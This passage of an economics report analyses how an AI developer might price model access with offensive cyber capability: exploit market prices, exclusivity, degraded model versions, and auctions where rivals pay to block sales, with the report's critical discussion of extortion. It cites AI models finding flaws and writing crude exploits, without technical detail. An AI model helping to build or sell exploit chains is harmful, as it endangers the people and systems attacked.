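AI could change these prices by different amounts for a bug, a working exploit and a full chain, which Pesoli and colleagues treat as separate products. In one of their examples, a thousand search runs with Mythos cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or no more than about $400–$800 each before anyone checked them. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to write Firefox exploits, which cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. Those two worked only in a test environment with some security features removed, and Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them. Neither figure is the cost of a reliable chain against a fully protected target.

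Pesoli and colleagues expect unchecked bug reports to become cheap, while dependable exploit chains remain a distinct and expensive product. They base this forecast on costs and incentives and don't model prices on the private market.

One argument that exploit prices will fall is that the cost of finding flaws is dropping quickly. Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, tested whether seven publicly available models could find a critical flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the flaw could not be found in May, but cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. One model that failed used 25 hours and $350 of computing. Xint knew in advance that there was a flaw to find, and Pesoli and colleagues warn that this kind of test is easier than an open-ended search. Even so, a tenfold drop in two months would put downward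 pressure on the price of any exploit that depends on an easily found bug.

More supply also shortens the time an exploit stays useful. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day in code that AI models search so heavily that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. D'Antoine, who runs the offensive security research firm Margin Research, says a half-day is as useful as any other zero-day for a short time, but a buyer has to assume that rivals and defenders will soon have it too. That would reduce both the price and the premium for exclusivity. An exploit found with an adversary's tools may also be compromised from the start, which could deter a government from using a foreign company's model.

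Exploits can sell quickly on criminal forums. The Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied exploit listings from January to October 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that some deals closed in less than six hours. In 2007, Miller wrote that high-end sales usually took one to two months, but the two markets are too different for this comparison to prove that AI sped up sales. The same study found that 77% of the flaws offered never received a public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). This gives some reason to doubt that outsiders quickly find everything on sale. Some of those flaws may be real and still secret, but others may never have existed, since BI.ZONE offers no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

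The opposing argument is that as flaws become easier to find, the exploits that remain scarce become more valuable. Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that a flaw found by asking a public model has almost no exclusivity, because other users can find it by asking the same question. Buyers who want something their rivals lack must compete for the flaws that public models miss. The paper notes that the highest advertised prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million more recently, while automated bug-finding tools kept improving.

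That price history is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures are advertised offers, and the highest come from Crowdfense's 2024 programme, which predates Mythos and the other 2026 models. They show that top prices stayed high despite earlier tools, but not how the current ones affect prices. Vlcek also works for AISLE, which sells a system for finding flaws that other tools miss.

There is better evidence that exploit chains are becoming harder to build. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that surveillance vendors have had to extend their chains to get past newer phone defences. Each extra defence can add another exploit to the chain, and a patch for any one of them can break it. Ellis adds that the holder must test and repair a chain after every update, which on well-defended products can eventually cost more than finding and building it did. AI makes some of that work cheaper,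 but it also helps defenders patch faster, so its effect on the total cost is unclear.

Buyers' alternatives limit how far exploit prices can rise. Ellis describes Chinese government customers paying the contractor i-Soon between $10,000 and $75,000 for access to an email account, regardless of how i-Soon obtained it. A buyer who mainly wants someone's messages may choose a stolen password over a phone exploit chain costing millions. Exploit chains should hold their price best when a buyer needs access to a well-defended device and has no cheaper way in.

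Both arguments can be right about different products. Prices for common bugs and simple exploits are likely to fall, and the premium on them should move towards 1 as exclusivity becomes impossible to deliver. Chains that need rare skills could keep a high premium or become more expensive. Too few completed sales from 2026 are public to show whether this has happened.

Better rival models could also change whether a developer earns more by selling access to its own model exclusively. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sole buyer would pay $100 million a year and two buyers would pay $40 million each. The premium is 2.5, so an exclusive sale earns $20 million more than selling to both. Then rivals release models that find many of the same flaws. A sole buyer would now pay only $60 million, and two buyers $36 million each, because sharing access with another customer matters less when outsiders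 can find many of the flaws anyway. The premium drops to about 1.7, and selling to both earns $12 million more than selling to one.

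## Choosing the number of buyers and the quality each receives

A developer can also sell to an intermediate number of buyers, or supply some of them with a *degraded version*, which is deliberately weakened to help the full version keep its value. Economists have studied these choices for information sold to investors and for patent licences, which also lose value when rivals share them.

### Why precise information loses value when everyone has it

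An analyst who knows what a company's shares are really worth can sell that knowledge to traders. If the shares are too cheap, informed traders buy them, which pushes the price up and removes the profit. The more certain the traders are, the more they buy, so a precise tip that everyone has is worth almost nothing to any of them. *A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) analysed how a sole seller should deal with this loss of value.

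Cespa (2007), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, restates their answer for a market with very many small traders. The analyst knows the true value but gives each trader a version with a random error of its own. The most that each trader will pay is

price = (γ/2) × ln(1 + s / (k + γ²s²u))

where s is the precision of the version sold, k is the precision of what everybody already knows, γ is the traders' tolerance for risk, and u is how predictable the orders of uninformed traders are. Unpredictable orders help to disguise the informed ones. The s on top is the advantage the trader gains from the tip, and the s² underneath is what the market price gives away because everyone else is trading on a tip too. With γ, k and u all set to 1, the price changes with precision as follows.

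| Precision of the version sold | Price each trader will pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

The analyst earns most by selling a tip with a precision of 1, which is only as reliable as what the traders already knew. A tip a hundred times as precise sells for about a fortieth of the price. In general, the best precision is √(k/u)/γ, so the analyst should sell vaguer tips when traders bet more boldly.

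The seller can also keep the information and sell its use. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares selling traders versions of the information with selling shares in a fund that trades on it. Traders who hold the information will trade on it as aggressively as suits them, while a fund manager can trade less so that the market price reveals less of it. When traders are identical and every share in the fund has the same price, direct sale captures more of the information's value to buyers, but the fund gives the seller more control over its use. Which earns more depends on how much the market price reveals. With more flexible pricing, the fund always earns more.

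Selling a finished exploit or a model's weights is like the direct sale, and selling a hacking service is like the fund. A provider that runs operations for ten customers can see that five of them depend on the same flaw and limit how often it uses that flaw, which it couldn't do if it had sold them the exploit. Dilution should therefore be milder for a service, which weakens the case for selling it exclusively. Hosted access to a model falls somewhere between the two, because the developer sees customers' requests but not the attacks they carry out with the results.

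Cespa extends the model to two trading periods and finds that the analyst competes with her own later products, because after selling one tip she is tempted to sell a better one that makes the first partly obsolete. She does best by selling a vaguer tip first and a more precise one later. AI developers release new models often, so a customer with exclusive use of this year's model has to worry that a rival will get next year's. An exclusive contract that doesn't cover the model's successors may be worth little beyond the next release. A manufacturer of durable goods can avoid this problem by renting them out, but Cespa points out that information can't be rented. An AI developer can rent out access to a model, although the customer keeps any exploits it has already made.

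### A few well-informed buyers or many poorly informed ones

Cespa's traders are each too small to affect the price. *Information Sales and Strategic Trading* (García and Sangiorgi, 2011) studies traders who dislike risk and are large enough to move the price. It finds that the seller should sell either very imprecise information to as many traders as possible or the most precise information to a small number. An earlier version with the same title (Garcia and Sangiorgi, 2007) limited the second option to a single buyer.

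The choice depends on how much risk one buyer will take. A cautious trader limits their bets even with excellent information, leaving some possible profit uncollected. Many traders can each take a small share of the risk and bet more in total. The 2007 version finds that selling to many traders is better for the seller when there is a lot of uninformed trading relative to the traders' risk tolerance.

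Lukyantseva (2020) finds in *Alternative data market regulation* that a seller earns the most from one buyer if buyers don't mind risk and all receive the same information. In the standard trading model that Lukyantseva builds on, n buyers with perfect information earn a combined profit proportional to √n/(n + 1), so two buyers together make 94% of what one would make, and ten make 57%. But if buyers make independent errors when they interpret the data, the seller can earn more by selling to several.

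Exclusive deals do happen. Lukyantseva cites an exchange in which a student asked an executive of the hedge fund Point72 how the fund's data on credit card purchases could help if everyone had the same information. The executive answered that the fund could arrange to be the only buyer.

Limited staff probably constrains the buyer of an offensive capability much as a limited appetite for risk constrains a trader. An agency with fifty operators can't use thousands of flaws, so a second agency could use many that the first would leave alone. Two customers of the same model can also find different flaws, much as traders can receive tips with independent errors. Both points favour selling model access to more than one buyer. A finished exploit is more like a tip that every trader receives word for word, which favours a single buyer.

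### How the form of competition changes the answer

*Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi) studies a firm that sells demand forecasts to companies competing in the same market. If the companies compete by setting prices, each one gains more from adjusting its price when the others adjust theirs in the same direction. A forecast is then worth more to a company when its competitors have it too, so the seller should sell its best forecast to all of them.

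If the companies compete by choosing how much to produce, the effect is reversed. A company that expects high demand wants to produce more, but it gains less from doing so if its competitors have seen the same forecast and expanded too. The seller still does best by selling every company the forecast at full accuracy when this competition is mild. Once competition is strong enough, the seller does best by excluding some companies, making the forecast less accurate, or both.

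In one example, the seller's forecast has a precision of 2 and each company's own information has a precision of 1. The seller should start restricting supply when the strength of competition passes 3. At a strength of 5, these three plans earn the same amount.

| Companies that get the full forecast | Companies that get a weaker forecast | Precision of the weaker forecast | Its price, as a share of the full price |
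|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | – | – |
| 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 43% |
| None | 100% | 0.67 | 60% |

Each plan earns about 7% more than selling the full forecast to everyone. The gain rises to 41% at a strength of 10 and 120% at a strength of 20. When the companies are alike, offering two qualities earns no more than limiting the number of buyers. When their production costs differ, the seller should give better forecasts to the companies with lower costs.

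Leaks make restriction more attractive. Companies will pay less for a forecast if they can partly work it out by watching their competitors. At a strength of 2, the seller would sell everyone the forecast at full precision if nothing leaked. With heavy leakage, it should cut the precision to 8% of the maximum, and it still earns far less than it would without leaks.

Two agencies that attack through the same flaw are more like the companies that choose how much to produce, because each agency's attacks make the other's access less secure. Published reports of attacks are the equivalent of the leak. Defenders may be closer to the companies that set prices. When other banks strengthen their systems, a bank becomes an easier target by comparison, so it has more reason to strengthen its own. That would favour selling the full version to all defenders.

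### Auctioning a limited number of licences

A patent holder also has to decide how many buyers to sell to. *How to License Intangible Property* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) studies a laboratory that has invented something useful to a group of competing firms. The amount a firm will pay for a licence depends on how many other firms have one, so the laboratory can earn more than it would by setting a price and selling to every firm that accepts it.

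The patent holder should announce a limited number of licences and auction them rather than sell at a posted price. Creane's *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* restates the reasoning with explicit formulas. A firm that declines a licence at a posted price leaves one fewer licensed competitor in the market, but a firm that loses an auction faces the full number because another firm wins the licence. Losing an auction is therefore worse than declining an offer, so firms bid more than they would pay at a posted price.

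Creane's formulas give the following results for four firms when a licence cuts the cost of each unit from 0.3 to 0.1. The market price is 1 minus total output, installing the invention is free, and revenues are shown multiplied by 1,000.

| Licences sold | Revenue at a posted price | Revenue from an auction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 115 | 128 |
| 3 | 134 | 144 |
| 4 | 128 | – |

The laboratory earns most by auctioning three licences and leaving one firm out. That firm's profit falls from 19.6 before the invention to 0.4, which is why the others bid so much. If the licence saves only half as much, cutting the cost from 0.3 to 0.2, three licences bring in 78.0 and four bring in 76.8, so excluding a firm gains little. Similarly, a developer whose AI model is only slightly better than its rivals has little reason to turn customers away.

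The laboratory can reach a different deal if it competes with its own customers. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, study two producers, one of which makes an invention. They find that the inventor won't license a major innovation to its competitor, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. An AI developer that sells security services would have a similar reason to keep a large lead for itself.

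Having to charge everyone the same price can also reduce the number of buyers, as Lukyantseva shows for financial data. Suppose two agencies would each pay $60 million to be the only two holders of a capability. A third would pay $30 million, but the first two would then pay only $50 million each. If the developer negotiates each price separately, adding the third agency raises its revenue from $120 million to $130 million. If it must set a single price, it would have to charge all three $30 million, for a total of $90 million, so it would sell only to the first two.

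The most profitable number of licences may not be the best number for society. Katz and Shapiro conclude that the seller typically spreads an invention too little. Creane finds that the seller can also spread an invention too widely when installing it is costly, because firms pay partly for profit they take from competitors, which is no gain to society. Offensive capabilities are a more extreme case, since much of the buyer's gain comes at the expense of the people it attacks. The usual argument that a monopolist sells too little is therefore unreliable here.

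### What a buyer will pay to keep its rival uninformed

The model by Bonatti and colleagues shows how competition can make an exclusive sale more profitable. Each buyer has to choose between two actions, such as which of two products to offer a customer, and only the seller knows which is right. A buyer's payoff is

v × (1 if it chooses correctly − α × the share of its rivals that choose correctly)

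where α is the strength of competition, as before, and v is how much the buyer has at stake. Bonatti and colleagues assume that only the buyer knows its v, but the main effect is easier to see if the seller knows it as well.

Suppose two buyers have stakes of 10 and 6, α is 0.8, and each buyer has an even chance of guessing correctly without help. Each knows that if it refuses to buy, the seller will inform its rival.

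If both buy, both choose correctly, and their payoffs are 10 × 0.2 = 2 for the larger buyer and 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 for the smaller. A buyer that refused would be right half the time and would face an informed rival, so its payoff would be 10 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −3 if it were the larger buyer and 6 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −1.8 if it were the smaller. The larger buyer will therefore pay up to 5 and the smaller one up to 3, which gives the seller 8.

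Now suppose the seller informs only the larger buyer. The smaller one guesses correctly half the time, so the larger buyer's payoff is 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6. Refusing would still leave it with −3, so it will pay up to 9. Of that, 5 is for the information and 4 is for its rival's ignorance. The seller earns 1 more from the exclusive sale than from selling to both.

| Strength of competition (α) | Revenue from both buyers | Revenue from the larger buyer alone |
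|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 |

The exclusive sale earns more when α times the larger stake exceeds the smaller stake, which here means an α above 0.6. If the buyers had equal stakes, α would have to be above 1, meaning that a rival's success would hurt a buyer more than the buyer's own success would help it. Exclusivity is therefore most profitable when the buyers compete hard and one has much more at stake than the other. The simple dilution formula doesn't capture this because it treats all buyers as alike and omits what they would pay to keep a rival out.

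The seller could charge the larger buyer even more if it could make the smaller one choose wrongly every time. But buyers can ignore advice or do the opposite, so they will follow it only if it is right at least as often as their own best guess. The seller therefore cannot make a rival choose correctly less often than the rival would by guessing. If both buyers could already guess correctly 75% of the time, selling to both would earn 4 and selling exclusively 4.5, half as much as before in each case.

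When the seller doesn't know how much each buyer has at stake, it has to design an offer that gives buyers a reason to reveal this. The best offer informs both buyers when both have little at stake, and only one when its stake is much larger than the other's. Stronger competition raises the seller's revenue, but it doesn't always lead to more exclusive supply. When competition is weak, the seller would sometimes prefer to mislead both of two low-value buyers, but they wouldn't tolerate this, so it informs one of them instead.

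For an AI developer, the floor is what an excluded customer can already do with other models, which the developer can't take away.

### Degraded versions of an AI model

Information companies already sell several qualities of the same product. Bimpikis and colleagues report that the market research firm IRI charged around $10,000 for a basic analysis of a client's market and between $100,000 and $500,000 for the premium one. They also treat late information as lower-quality information. Financial data firms have charged for very short head starts. Lukyantseva recounts that in 2013 New York's attorney general asked Thomson Reuters to stop giving a small group of clients its consumer-sentiment data two seconds before the rest.

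An AI developer has at least four ways to weaken what a customer gets.

| Method | What the customer loses | How the full version could lose value anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that refuse to write exploits | Ready-made attacks | The customer reports the flaws it finds, and their makers patch them |
| A cap on usage | Flaws that take many searches to find | Many capped customers together search as much as one without a cap |
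| A delay | The first chance to use new flaws | The full version's buyer still needs those flaws when the others arrive |
| A weaker model | Flaws that are hard to find | The weaker model finds enough of the same flaws |

Safeguards protect the full version from rival attackers but not from defenders, whose patches lower its value if its buyers are attackers.

How well a delay works depends on how long flaws last. If researchers with other models will find a flaw within weeks, a two-month head start gives the first buyer nearly all of the flaw's value. But in Ablon's study, outsiders had disclosed few of the flaws after a year. Exploits like those would still have most of their useful life left when the delayed customers got access, so a buyer would pay much less for the head start than for lasting exclusivity.

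A second sale can be worthwhile with a degraded version of the model when it would not be with the full one. In the illustration with invented numbers, a sole buyer would pay $100 million a year, and two buyers of the full version would pay $40 million each. Suppose the second buyer instead gets the model six months late and pays $30 million, and this sale reduces what the first buyer will pay to $85 million. The developer then earns $115 million, compared with $100 million from an exclusive sale and $80 million from selling two full versions. If the second sale had reduced the first buyer's payment by $35 million instead of $15 million, the total would have been $95 million, less than from an exclusive sale. Adding a degraded version increases the developer's revenue only if the new customer pays more than the existing ones stop paying.

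The first buyer may also switch to the cheaper version. Suppose the delayed model is worth $50 million to it and sells for $30 million. Buying that version would gain it $20 million, so it would pay only $65 million for a full version worth $85 million to it. Total revenue drops to $95 million, and the exclusive sale again earns more. A developer that approves each customer individually can avoid this by refusing to sell the first buyer the cheaper version, but it can't if both versions are on general sale.

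A promise to supply nobody else would normally rule out selling degraded versions. To sell them, the developer would have to limit the promise to the full model or to a fixed initial period, and define what counts as a degraded version. A buyer would want that definition to limit what other customers can achieve rather than how many searches they can run, because the same number of searches achieves more as the model gets better at searching.

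### Where a model differs from a trading signal

In the simplest of these models, traders use a tip once, and they all use it to compete for the same profit. An AI model, by contrast, has many uses in which its customers don't compete. A hospital that uses it to summarise patient records takes nothing away from a bank that uses it to write software. A developer that delayed or weakened the whole model to protect its value for attack would lose revenue from these other uses. It would do better to use safeguards that restrict only the offensive capability. Safeguards can't fully separate offensive from defensive uses, however, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

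One more poorly informed trader moves a share price only slightly, so many weak buyers can coexist, but one careless customer can expose a shared exploit and ruin it for everyone. Selling to as many buyers as possible, as an investment newsletter does, therefore looks much less attractive for exploits than for share tips. A degraded version sold to less skilled attackers could even be worse for the main buyer than a full version sold to careful ones.

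Buyers' skill affects the developer's revenue as well as the risk. Lukyantseva finds that an unregulated data seller does best by offering its highest-quality data to a select group of the most competent funds. Similarly, a developer might prefer two experienced agencies to ten inexperienced customers because the agencies would get more out of the model and be less likely to expose what it finds. But these agencies may also be each other's strongest rivals, so either might pay a great deal for the developer to refuse the other.

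## Counting what rivals would pay to prevent a sale

A party with no use for an offensive capability may still pay to keep it away from a rival. Economists call the harm that a sale does to someone outside the deal a *negative externality*. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) studied how a seller can earn the most when a sale harms the parties that miss out, in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*. They found that the seller sometimes earns the most by selling to nobody and charging everyone who feared a sale.

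### How fear raises a bid

A party's *own value* is what it gains from having the capability, compared with nobody having it. An *imposed loss* is what one party loses if another gets the capability.

In the illustration with invented numbers, three parties each value sole possession of the capability at $100 million. Suppose each would lose $80 million if a rival got it. A party that expects a rival to win the auction if it doesn't will bid up to $180 million, because winning gains it $100 million and avoids an $80 million loss.

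A bid therefore depends on who the bidder thinks will win otherwise. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) show in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* that, as a result, the same auction can have two quite different outcomes. Suppose A and B would each lose $80 million if the other won but only $20 million if C won, while C would lose $50 million if either of them won. If A and B expect to compete with each other, the price reaches $180 million. If A expects to compete with C, A stops bidding at $120 million and C wins at that price. An analyst who asks what a party would pay should specify who would get the capability if that party didn't.

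### Collecting from parties that get nothing

In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. The seller can also collect from the other parties by threatening to sell to the rival that a party fears most if that party refuses to take part. In the illustration, each party would lose $80 million by refusing, so each will pay almost that much for a deal in which no party gets the capability. The seller collects almost $240 million in total and keeps the capability, whereas selling it would bring in $180 million.

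If the seller knows every value and loss, the most it can earn is

revenue = the sum of each party's worst feared loss + the larger of zero and (the best buyer's own value − the losses it imposes on the others)

The best buyer is the one with the largest amount in brackets, who may not be the buyer with the highest own value.

| Loss to each excluded party | Revenue from keeping the capability | Revenue from selling it to one party |
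|---|---|---|
| $30m | $90m | $130m |
| $50m | $150m | $150m |
| $80m | $240m | $180m |

A developer earns more by keeping a capability than by selling it when the other parties' combined loss from the sale would exceed the capability's value to the buyer. If that value is $100 million and there are three parties including the buyer, each of the other two must stand to lose more than $50 million. With ten parties, the threshold falls to about $11 million each, so even moderate fear of a sale can make keeping the capability more profitable if enough parties share it.

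When a sale goes ahead in this example, only the buyer pays, because the excluded parties already suffer the worst outcome they feared. An excluded party may also pay if it fears one rival more than another. Suppose A and B would each lose $80 million if C got the capability, and every other imposed loss is $10 million. The seller should sell to A for $180 million and charge B $70 million for choosing A over C, earning $250 million in total, compared with $170 million from keeping the capability.

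In the $80 million case, the parties pay $240 million just to leave things as they were. They would be better off if they all refused to take part. But Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller can break such a boycott by offering to sell the object to any party that returns, at a price slightly below what the object is worth to that party.

### Whether the seller would carry out the threat

Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to whatever it announces, including a sale it would later regret. Without that assumption, a threat to sell works only if the seller would gain from carrying it out.

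Suppose A refuses to pay in the $80 million case. Applying the formula to the two remaining parties gives $180 million from selling to B and $160 million from keeping the capability, so the seller would sell. If the loss were $120 million instead, selling to B would bring in $220 million and keeping the capability $240 million. The seller would then prefer to keep the capability and collect from the other two, leaving A unpunished. If A foresees this, it won't pay, so the threat can fail when the parties stand to lose the most.

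The law can also weaken the developer's threat to sell. The buyer a party fears most may be a hostile state that the developer's government would never let it supply. The developer's maximum price then depends on the most feared buyer it could realistically sell to.

Whoever pays also has to believe that the developer won't sell later. Ukraine made its commitment believable by dismantling its nuclear weapons. Lu (2006), in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, finds that a seller may do best by destroying an unsold object, or by threatening to destroy it if a buyer stays out. An AI developer could delete a model's weights, but its staff would still know how to train another.

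Jehiel and Moldovanu also describe a market in which nobody can make promises about later sales and each owner can resell until a deadline. The final owner then doesn't depend on who owned the object first. A buyer and seller can also leave out a party that objects to their deal. A threatened party has less reason to pay in such a market, because blocking one sale may not change who ends up with the capability.

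### When the threatened parties work together, or don't

Jehiel and colleagues also assume that the parties can't pay one another. If they can, the three parties in the illustration could agree to boycott the developer and compensate any member tempted to break the agreement. Some such agreement would leave the group better off under almost any plan the seller could choose, unless one buyer's own value is very large. But if the seller expects a particular agreement, it can design an offer that tempts some members to leave the agreement.

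In the $80 million case, no arrangement is stable if the parties and the developer can make any deal they like. The three parties can avoid paying anything by acting together, but any one of them could break away and share a gain of $100 million with the developer. This instability is a reason to doubt any precise forecast of what a group of threatened governments would pay.

Threatened parties may also each wait for another to pay. Suppose a hostile buyer values a capability at $60 million, and a sale to that buyer would cost each of two allied agencies $80 million. Neither agency has any use for the capability. Each would pay $60 million to block the sale if necessary, but would prefer that the other paid. An ordinary auction would raise about $60 million at most, while a seller that charged both agencies for not selling could collect $160 million.

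*Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Auctions with Negative Externalities* (Hu, Kagel and colleagues, 2013) tested this kind of free riding in a laboratory. In each auction, three people bid for an item worth between 0 and 100 to each of them. If one particular bidder won, the other two each lost 70. When the price rose in visible steps, a threatened bidder often dropped out early and left the other to stop the harmful bidder. Once only one threatened bidder remained against the harmful one, that person kept bidding until the price reached roughly what the item was worth to them plus 70.

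With sealed bids, a threatened bidder could not see whether the other had dropped out. The harmful bidder won more often under sealed bids, but the seller also earned more, so a developer that wanted to profit from its customers' fears would have a reason to keep their offers secret from one another.

Coordination failure may be a bigger problem than free riding. In *An Experimental Study of Auctions with Externalities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), bidders failed to coordinate more often than they free-rode. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people react more strongly when someone else's win harms them than when it benefits them. Neither experiment can show how governments would behave with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

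### When the seller can make copies

The 1996 model has one indivisible object, but a developer can sell the same capability many times. If a party refuses to pay, the developer could punish it by supplying all of its rivals. Data is also easy to copy, and in *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities*, Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2020) find that a data seller can earn more when firms can pay to stop others from getting the data. In the model by Bonatti and colleagues, the seller can charge a buyer that receives no useful information, provided the buyer's rivals don't always receive the right answer either.

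Whether the developer should still keep the capability depends on how much harm each additional holder does. The table extends the $80 million case. A copy is worth $100 million to each party whether or not its rivals have one, and the harm from rivals' copies is counted separately.

| Copies sold | Revenue if each rival with a copy costs a party another $80m | Revenue if a party loses $80m however many rivals have a copy |
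|---|---|---|
| 0 | $480m | $240m |
| 1 | $420m | $180m |
| 2 | $360m | $200m |
| 3 | $300m | $300m |

If each additional rival with the capability adds to a party's losses, the developer earns most by selling nothing. If only the first rival causes a loss, the developer earns most by selling to all three, because a party that already faces a rival with the capability still gains $100 million from its own copy. Real cases probably fall in between, since a second hostile state with the model adds some danger but perhaps less than the first. Selling two or three copies would also bring in less revenue if the buyers' attacks exposed flaws they all relied on.

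### When the seller doesn't know the losses

The threat is harder to price when the seller doesn't know how much harm each buyer would do. In a second version of Jehiel and colleagues' model, each party keeps private how much it values the purchase and how much loss it would impose on others.

Their example, scaled to the illustration, has two parties. Each party's own value for the object is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and so is the loss it would impose on the other party by buying it. The seller does best by selling to the party with the higher own value if that value is above $75 million, and keeping the object otherwise. Without the imposed losses, the cut-off would be $50 million.

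The seller keeps the object 56% of the time. Each party pays at least $37.5 million, even if it values the object too little to ever win. The seller earns about $111 million on average, compared with about $42 million if a sale harmed nobody.

This plan ignores how dangerous each buyer is. A buyer's offer doesn't depend on the harm it would do to others, so the seller has to assume the average harm of $50 million. The seller would accept a buyer that gains $80 million and costs the other party $95 million, but turn away one that gains $70 million and costs the other party only $10 million. A developer that investigates its customers could avoid some of these mistakes, but threatened parties would still have a reason to understate their fears if the developer charged them based on those fears.

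### Payments that governments have made and refused

Jehiel and colleagues begin with Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had little use for the old weapons, but they feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments. According to the paper, the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid in 1994, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

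These payments fit the model only loosely. Some of the money covered the cost of dismantling the weapons, and Ukraine had good reason to give them up even without a reward, since by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. The paper also gives no evidence that Ukraine threatened to sell a missile to anyone.

A rival can also offer a trade concession instead of money to prevent a sale. In the paper's example, China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States then agreed to lift an embargo on satellite exports to China.

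In 1997 the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighter jets from Moldova, mainly to keep them from Iran. Defense Secretary William Cohen said that "rogue states", including Iran, had wanted to buy the jets (Kozaryn 1997, *U.S. Buys Moldovan MiG-29 Fighters*). RFE/RL (1997) attributed the deal to a bidding war between the United States and Iran. This is a clear example of a buyer bidding more because of the loss that a rival's purchase would impose on it. Buying the jets was enough to keep them from Iran, but buying access to an AI model doesn't stop others from buying it too unless the developer also promises exclusivity.

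Governments can also refuse to pay. North Korea was willing to discuss limiting its exports of missile technology for enough money, but the United States refused to pay $1 billion a year for a halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate*. In the model, a threatened party can only pay or accept the risk of a sale. A real government might also be able to ban the sale, penalise the buyer or strengthen its defences. The loss it fears is therefore an upper limit on what it would pay, and the actual amount may be much lower.

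### The "countries plan" at OpenAI

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed making money from competition between governments. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan to Pit World*, the discussions took place in 2017 and became known inside the company as the "countries plan". Page Hedley, then a policy and ethics adviser, had suggested an international body to cooperate on AI safety and avoid an arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested instead that the company could profit from the rivalry between major powers, including China and Russia, for example by getting them to bid against each other.

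Hedley objected that the company was discussing what might be the most destructive technology ever invented and asking what would happen if it sold that technology to Putin. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund the company, and said this implied that refusing would be "kind of dangerous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that executives liked the plan but dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

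OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". It says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that people at most discussed, at a high level, possible ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time showing the plan was real. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the plan as a national security concern in an interview for Lawfare.

If the reports are right, the plan relied on the same pressure as the model. Each government would have paid partly because it feared what would happen if a rival paid and it didn't, even though all of them might have been better off if none had paid. But OpenAI had no such capability to sell in 2017, and governments would have been funding its development. The reports don't suggest that OpenAI planned to charge them for *not* selling, so the plan resembles a bidding war more than the model's most profitable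 outcome, in which the seller keeps the object and everyone pays.

### Where payment becomes extortion

One way to separate compensation from extortion is to ask what the seller would do if nobody paid it to hold back. A developer that turns away a willing buyer loses revenue, and a payment that replaces that revenue is compensation. In the $80 million case, a buyer with no fear of its rivals would pay $100 million. The developer could collect $240 million for not selling, so $140 million of that depends on the parties' fear of one another. The model's seller would also respond to a party that refused to pay by selling to whichever buyer would hurt that party most, even if another buyer offered more. Such a sale looks much more like extortion because it makes sense only as a punishment.

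It also matters where the danger came from and whether the payment ends it. Ukraine inherited its missiles and dismantled them. A developer that built an offensive capability to charge those it frightened would be in a much worse position, especially if it demanded payment every year. The law varies between countries, and a demand for money can be illegal even when carrying out the threat would be legal, as in some kinds of blackmail.

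An analyst estimating a developer's revenue should therefore include the extra amount a buyer would bid to keep the capability from a rival, as the United States did with the Moldovan jets. The analyst should count payments from parties that get nothing only if someone has offered them and the developer could lawfully accept. In the $80 million case, the analyst would put the developer's maximum revenue at $180 million, although the model gives $240 million.

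## Checking whether exclusivity can be kept

A buyer pays for exclusivity by the month, in effect, and stops getting value from it as soon as someone else has the same capability. In the illustration with invented numbers, a sole buyer would pay $100 million a year, so a two-year exclusive right is worth $200 million. If d is 0.4, the capability is worth only $40 million a year to that buyer once a rival has it too. Over two years, the right is therefore worth

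$80 million + ($5 million × the number of months as sole holder)

Shared use for 24 months would be worth the $80 million, and each month without a rival adds $5 million. An analyst has to estimate how many months the buyer will have without a rival. Exclusivity can end in four ways, and the signs are easy to misread.

| What ends exclusivity | What the buyer may notice | What else could explain it |
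|---|---|---|
| The seller supplies someone else | Another attacker uses the same code | Somebody stole the code |
| A thief or a customer passes it on | The same code turns up with a broker or a criminal group | The seller sold it again |
| Someone else finds the same flaw | Different code attacks the flaw, or its maker patches it | The buyer's own attacks exposed the flaw |
| Another developer builds an equal model | The new model does as well in tests | The tests are too easy to tell the models apart |

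### When the seller sells again

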